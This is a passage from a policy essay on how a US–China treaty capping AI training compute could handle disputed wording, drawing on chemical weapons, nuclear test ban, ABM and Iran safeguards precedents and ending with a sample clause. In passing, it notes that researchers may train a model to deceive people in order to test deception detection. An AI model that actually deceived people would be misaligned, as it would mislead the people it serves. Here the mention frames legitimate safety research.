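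Shulgin's objection is weak, because the Convention deliberately bans weapons by purpose and not only by list. The argument about amendment is stronger, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires a later agreement about a treaty's meaning to be between the parties, and ten of them voted no. But the supporters were applying the limit on type and quantity already in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they had the better reading of it. Requiring consensus would also have let Russia veto a decision that reflected badly on its own operation in 2002.

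Supporters didn't agree on the decision's effect either. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) announced that the decision forbade such aerosols in national law enforcement. South Korea's delegate, who also supported the decision, thought it created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. The dispute over voting was still going in November 2025, when a senior Chinese diplomat complained that OPCW members called for votes too readily, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster.

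### How far the ban held

The treaty's core commitment survived the dispute over police chemicals. By the end of 2021, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of about 99 percent of the chemical weapons that members had declared. Even the four governments that rejected the decision reaffirmed their commitment to a world without chemical weapons.

Syria was one of those four, and it had used such weapons after joining the Convention in 2013. In April 2020, the OPCW's investigators accused its military of chemical attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights only in April 2021, four years after the attacks. This was the first such suspension in the OPCW's history (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). By that December, Syria hadn't completed any of the steps required to regain them. The attacks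 had nothing to do with the wording of the police exemption, so clearer wording would not have prevented them.

The exemption may matter more in Ukraine. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, Ukraine has reported over 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals since 2022, and the OPCW has confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from several incidents. Those samples don't establish who used it. A country may also legally keep CS for its police, so even if inspectors found a warehouse full of it, that wouldn't necessarily be a violation.

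No member openly rejects the ban on chemical weapons, but it didn't protect people in Syria from chemical attack. Members could punish a violation only slowly, and they never used the challenge inspection, the Convention's strongest form of inspection.

### An exemption for AI safety research

An AI treaty would probably need exemptions too. Researchers may have to train a model to deceive people to test whether they can detect deception. A military may want a model that finds flaws in its own software before an enemy does, but the same model could also find flaws in the enemy's software.

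Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP except for "safety research, including evaluations". An American laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP to attack computer networks, and says it will use the model to test defences. The laboratory could argue, as defenders of the broad police exemption did, that "including" makes evaluations only one example of safety research. China could reply that the exemption covers tests of existing models and doesn't permit training a more dangerous one. An exemption for "defence" would be even harder to check, because the laboratory could also refuse to explain the work on security grounds.

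The Convention partly addresses defence research on chemicals. Members may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals to test protective equipment. A few grams of nerve agent are enough to test a gas mask but too little to supply an army. Members must declare production above 100 grams a year.

A similar cap on FLOP would limit how capable an exempt model could become, but not how widely its owner could use it, because the weights are easy to copy. The treaty would also need to control what happens to the model after the research. It could require exempt runs to take place in a data centre that both countries monitor, forbid anyone to take the weights out, and set a date for deleting them. A safety laboratory could probably accept those terms, but a military that wanted to keep using its model could not, so the two governments should negotiate a defence exemption separately instead of letting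 it depend on how "safety" is interpreted.

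## How an agreement can allow differing readings and keep its core

Even if negotiators define "safety research" and "defence" carefully, their governments may later disagree about a phrase left undefined. An agreement on training runs will therefore have to keep working while its parties disagree about parts of it. The four arms-control treaties all had to do this, with mixed results.

### Eight cases compared

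| Case | Main duty | Disputed words | Who decides | Effect on the core commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | "training run", "worrisome" | A council with American and Chinese vetoes | Untested |
| EU AI Act | Report models above 10^25 FLOP | "cumulative" computation | The Commission, then the EU's court | In force, with little testing so far |
| Technical checks | Show that a run matches its record | What counts as a match | Nobody yet | Untested |
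| US–China proposals | Warn of incidents or large runs | "incident", "in advance" | The two governments, if they agree | No binding commitment yet |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | No test above 150 kilotons | "slight, unintended" breaches | Each government for itself | Survived |
| ABM Treaty | No nationwide missile defence | "currently consisting of" | Each government, with Congress restraining the American one | Survived the dispute, ended by withdrawal |
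| Safeguards in Iran | Declare nuclear plants and admit inspectors | "as early as possible" | The IAEA's Board, then the Security Council | Formally in force, but inspectors can't confirm it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | "law enforcement including" riot control | A vote of the members | Survived the dispute, though Syria broke the ban |

In the four arms-control cases, a disputed phrase never destroyed the core commitment by itself. The United States left the ABM Treaty through its exit clause. Syria used weapons that were banned under every reading of the Convention, and Iran's most serious failures concerned undeclared uranium rather than the deadline for declaring a plant.

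Vague wording still did damage. It gave Iran a legal argument for keeping Fordow secret for about two years, and it helped the Soviet Union defend the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years after American satellites found it. The sample is also biased, because talks that collapsed over a phrase left no treaty to study.

### How typical the cases are

Research using a database at Uppsala University allows a partial check. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms, such as a right to visit a factory or to install a camera, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

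In two-party treaties, the parties almost always inspected each other. In larger treaties, they did so under 53 percent of the mechanisms, and an international body inspected under the rest. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits the two-party pattern, since American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions. The Iranian and chemical weapons cases are slightly less typical, because both involve permanent international inspectorates. The MIRI draft mixes the two approaches, since nearly every country could join but American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each large training run.

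International bodies are responsible for 9 of the 13 mechanisms through which one country can challenge another's suspected violation, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms, according to Chennery and colleagues. A US–China treaty that followed the usual two-party pattern would have national inspectors and nobody neutral to interpret what they found.

In the data, all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means are in two-party treaties, and so are all seven bans on concealment. Scher and colleagues depart from this precedent in the MIRI draft by putting both into a text meant for the whole world. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think protecting national technical means in this way would be new and useful in a multilateral AI treaty.

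In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, but the following decade produced none.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 nuclear treaty START I came first with 58.69, followed by its successor New START with 56.84, the INF Treaty with 53.74 and the 2015 Iran deal with 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, though a biological weapon could kill enormous numbers of people. Miars and colleagues conclude that the politics of the negotiations explain such outliers better than the danger of the weapons. The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest, because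 the ranking depends on weights the team chose.

These agreements had strong verification, but the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures don't measure how often parties read a clause differently, so they can't show how much harm ambiguity usually does. The percentages for inspectors also give a treaty with ten mechanisms ten times the weight of a treaty with one.

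### Drafting devices and their costs

Drafters can keep the core commitment short and hard to amend, and put numbers, lists and procedures in annexes that a smaller body can change. Scher and colleagues leave much of their detail to annexes, citing nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA settles the specifics with each country.

An annex goes out of date if one member can block every change. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decide by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists on its own, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). But making the annex easy to change is also risky. If a council raised the limit from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, the agreement would still contain a ban but would allow a run six times the size of the 90-day example in the first section.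 It would be safer to let a technical body lower the limit immediately but require every party's consent to raise it.

Engineers might build the annex's rules into the chips. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann describes a secure processor that would block computations forbidden by rules that governments set together and could later change. New rules could then spread quickly, but so could a mistaken or malicious update.

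Agreed statements work best on a narrow phrase that both governments want to clarify, such as "tested in an ABM mode" in 1978. Both governments must agree to them and sometimes a legislature must approve them, which is why the missile-defence statements of 1997 never took effect. The statements themselves may also need interpreting, as Agreed Statement D did.

A government that can't get an agreed statement may announce its own reading of a clause when it signs. This is an interpretive declaration if it only explains how the government understands the clause, and a reservation if it excludes or changes the clause's legal effect for that government. The Vienna Convention prohibits reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. In a two-party treaty, a reservation amounts to a request to renegotiate.

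Declarations reveal disagreements early but don't bind the other parties. Suppose China declares at signature that each round of training counts separately, and the United States says nothing. China could later claim that the United States had accepted its reading, and the United States could reply that it had no duty to object. A treaty could prevent this dispute by requiring the other parties to answer every declaration before the treaty enters into force. It should also forbid disguised reservations, such as a declaration that "training" doesn't include post-training.

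The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act resemble an interpretive declaration, but companies have reason to follow them because the Commission can impose fines. China and the United States would have no power to fine each other.

Tolerance bands, such as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's allowance for slight breaches and the EU's 30 percent margin for compute estimates, prevent small errors from leading to accusations. But developers may treat the top of the band as the real limit. A band that covers only outsiders' measurement errors is harder to exploit than one that also covers the developer's own total.

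The parties could also agree to follow the stricter reading while a clause is in dispute, much as Reagan kept SDI within the narrow reading. Developers would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, but a rival government might dispute a clause just to delay a foreign company. The parties could limit how many such disputes a government can raise each year, or make it pay for baseless ones, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for abusive inspection requests.

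Expert panels can narrow a technical dispute. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on advance warning, Daley (2026) wants the parties to agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating a test should cover. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a panel trusted by all parties could keep sensitive methods secret while publishing its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Such a panel might have shortened the argument over Soviet explosions.

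Both sides of the debate over a complete nuclear test ban had technical arguments, but the science couldn't determine how much remaining doubt was acceptable. Daley gives the example of exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles its seismic signal. Opponents of the ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country caught doing it. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods for verifying the ban, and AI experts would have to work much faster.

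Deadlines stop a government from getting its way by never answering, but only if the treaty specifies what happens when one passes. They can also help negotiators finish. The countries that wrote the treaty banning cluster munitions gave themselves two years and allowed voting, so that no state had a veto. Tefera and colleagues report that 111 states signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on training runs would achieve little without the United States and China.

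### Agreement without shared reasons

Governments can accept the same rule for different reasons. Sunstein (1995) describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* how participants in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on a fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. He argues in his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that such agreements also matter outside the law, including in democratic discussion.

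Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds a second kind of agreement, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but leave open how it applies. He considers such agreements crucial to writing constitutions.

A treaty between rivals is much safer if it specifies what each side must do. The United States might agree to give advance notice of training runs above 10^24 FLOP because it fears a surprise, and China might agree because it fears an accident. Each would still know what it had to report. If they promised only to "train AI responsibly", each could decide for itself what that required.

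*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, but to agreements between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers, not between states. The two groups could, for example, support the same policy on disinformation without agreeing on which future they fear. The paper recommends such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and practical action is urgent, and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an earlier success.

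Stix and Maas also describe drawbacks. Such an agreement may be brittle because nobody has explored where it stops applying. It is a stopgap, and adopting it too early could cut short a discussion that would have led to better policy. A careless version may contain only broad principles, which they call "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it hides the disagreement without producing any action. Their remedy is to stay close to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

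Leaving the reasons out of an agreement between states creates another problem, because an interpreter can't easily rely on a treaty's purpose if the parties never shared one. For example, in the hypothetical method from the ABM section, one model writes another's weights with very little computing. A government that joined to prevent dangerous models would want to ban this method, while one that joined to avoid a costly race for chips might welcome it. An agreement that leaves out its reasons therefore needs more exact duties than one that states them.

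### Deliberate ambiguity

Negotiators sometimes go further and leave the duty itself vague. Vague wording can get an agreement signed when a precise text would force one government to give way in public. It can also protect secrets, as when American negotiators in 1972 avoided revealing their laser research. It can also leave time for a problem to become easier to solve. The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests took effect in practice long before anyone agreed on how to measure it, and better science and joint experiments later resolved much of the disagreement.

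The main objection is that ambiguity only postpones the conflict and meanwhile gives the less scrupulous party an advantage. Suppose a careful government stops its developers at 10^24 FLOP by the strictest count, while its rival uses a lenient count and reaches 1.3 × 10^24 by the strict one, which gives it 30 percent more computing in every run. The careful government's companies will then press it to adopt the lenient count, and the real limit will rise without anyone amending the treaty.

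The postponed argument may also come at a worse time. The two sides can agree on a rule more easily before either knows which reading will favour it than after a company has spent a billion dollars on a new method. The dispute over lasers took 13 years to arise, and neither government had a weapon ready to deploy, whereas AI developers might have a product within months.

The objection is therefore strong for words that determine how much a party may train or whether inspectors can enter a building. It is weaker for reporting formats and other procedures, where the two governments can correct a misunderstanding before anyone gains much from it.

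### How far counts may differ

For disputes about FLOP, a simple test can help identify which differences are tolerable. It is an illustration, not a rule from any treaty or proposal. Let L be the legal limit and r the ratio between the strictest and the most lenient count of the same run. Let D be the highest amount, by the strictest count, that the parties consider acceptable. Differing counts are tolerable only if:

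L × r ≤ D

A developer using the most lenient count can train until that count reaches L. The strictest count of the same run is then L × r. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a ratio of 1.3:

10^24 × 1.3 = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

D must be at least that high. If the parties can't accept anything above 10^24, they can either agree on one way of counting or lower the legal limit to about 7.7 × 10^23 (10^24 ÷ 1.3).

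The table shows how the test applies to differences from earlier sections. The ratio is also the multiple of the legal limit that the parties would have to find acceptable.

| Source of the difference | Lenient count (FLOP) | Strict count (FLOP) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training steps, counted singly or together | 8 × 10^23 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.34 |
| Outside estimate at 30 or 50 percent utilisation | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 1.67 |
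| Attempts in reinforcement learning, left out or included | 0.5 × 10^23 | 2.17 × 10^23 | 4.3 |
| Pre-training plus 100 small rounds, counted singly or together | 8 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 12.3 |

The ratio in the last row has no upper limit, because each extra round raises the strict count but leaves the lenient one at 8 × 10^23. No value of D would be high enough, so the treaty has to define how to add up successive rounds. A test job on the actual cluster can shrink the utilisation gap, however, and a tolerance band can cover what remains.

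Negotiators could easily underestimate r. The EU's 30 percent margin gives a ratio of 1.3 only if one estimate is exact. If one is 30 percent too low and the other 30 percent too high, the ratio is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.86. The ratios from separate disagreements also multiply together. Governments that disagree over both the four training steps and utilisation could reach totals that differ by a factor of about 2.2.

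The test's greatest weakness is its reliance on D, the amount of computing at which training would produce dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows this amount, and two governments may disagree about it more than about how to count computing. D also falls as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate the MIRI drafters cite, a D of 1.5 × 10^24 would fall to 1.3 × 10^24 in about 48 days.

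The test also omits undeclared runs, which nobody counts, and methods that produce a capable model with little computing. It doesn't consider fairness either, so an arrangement could pass and still anger the government that counts strictly and trains less.

### A sample clause

A two-party clause that combines several of these devices might read:

> (1) No Party may train a model, or allow anyone to train it, beyond a total of 10^24 FLOP. The total covers all training of that model by anyone after this Agreement takes effect, and all computation that produces material for that training. (2) Any process that sets or changes a model's parameters is training. Until both Parties add a new method to Annex A, developers may use it only on models with at most one billion parameters, and must report the results. (3) If the Parties disagree about what to count, the reading that gives the higher total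 applies until a joint expert panel decides. If the panel does not decide within 30 days, that reading remains in force. (4) An outside estimate between 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP leads to consultation and does not prove a breach. A log that both Parties have authenticated overrides the estimate. (5) Each Party must admit inspectors within 24 hours to any site the other names, up to three times a year. If a Party refuses and does not offer other convincing evidence within five days, the other Party may suspend its own duties under this Agreement.

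The clause settles the dispute over cumulative counting. A developer that pre-trains a new model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and post-trains it twice with 0.9 × 10^23 each time has used 9.8 × 10^23 and has 0.2 × 10^23 left, so a third round of the same size would be illegal. Passing the model to another company wouldn't help, as it would under the EU's one-third criterion.

Paragraph 1 covers the computation a teacher model uses to write examples for a student, but the words "produces material" leave it unclear whether training the teacher counts too. Under paragraph 3, it would count until the panel decided otherwise, which protects the limit but gives the rival a reason to keep its experts from reaching a decision. The clause would also let DeepSeek-R1 receive another 10^24 FLOP of training, ten times what the MIRI draft allows, so negotiators would probably want a lower limit for models that already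 exist.

A new training method would cause a dispute that the clause could limit but not resolve. If an American company discovered a way to have one model write another's weights, paragraph 2 would count that as training, so the company could use the method only on small models. The two governments could keep arguing about whether the method is safe without either being in breach. China could still withhold approval for commercial reasons.

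Containment would also depend heavily on honesty. The method needs only 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in less than 18 hours under the MIRI drafters' assumptions. Inspectors who monitor large clusters would probably not notice such a small run, so a violation would probably be discovered only through an employee or the finished model.

The clause would fail if a party kept refusing access. Suppose China names the building in Nevada, and the United States refuses to open it and offers only electricity bills. A panel would have no ambiguous phrase to interpret. Under paragraph 5, China would know within six days whether it will get access, but by then 1,000 hidden H100s could have completed about half of a run of 10^24 FLOP.

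A single refusal might have an innocent explanation, such as an intelligence agency having computers in the same building. The parties could therefore add intermediate penalties, and Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending mutual market access. But if the United States kept refusing, China would have to either suspend its own duties or keep limiting its companies without knowing whether the United States was doing the same.
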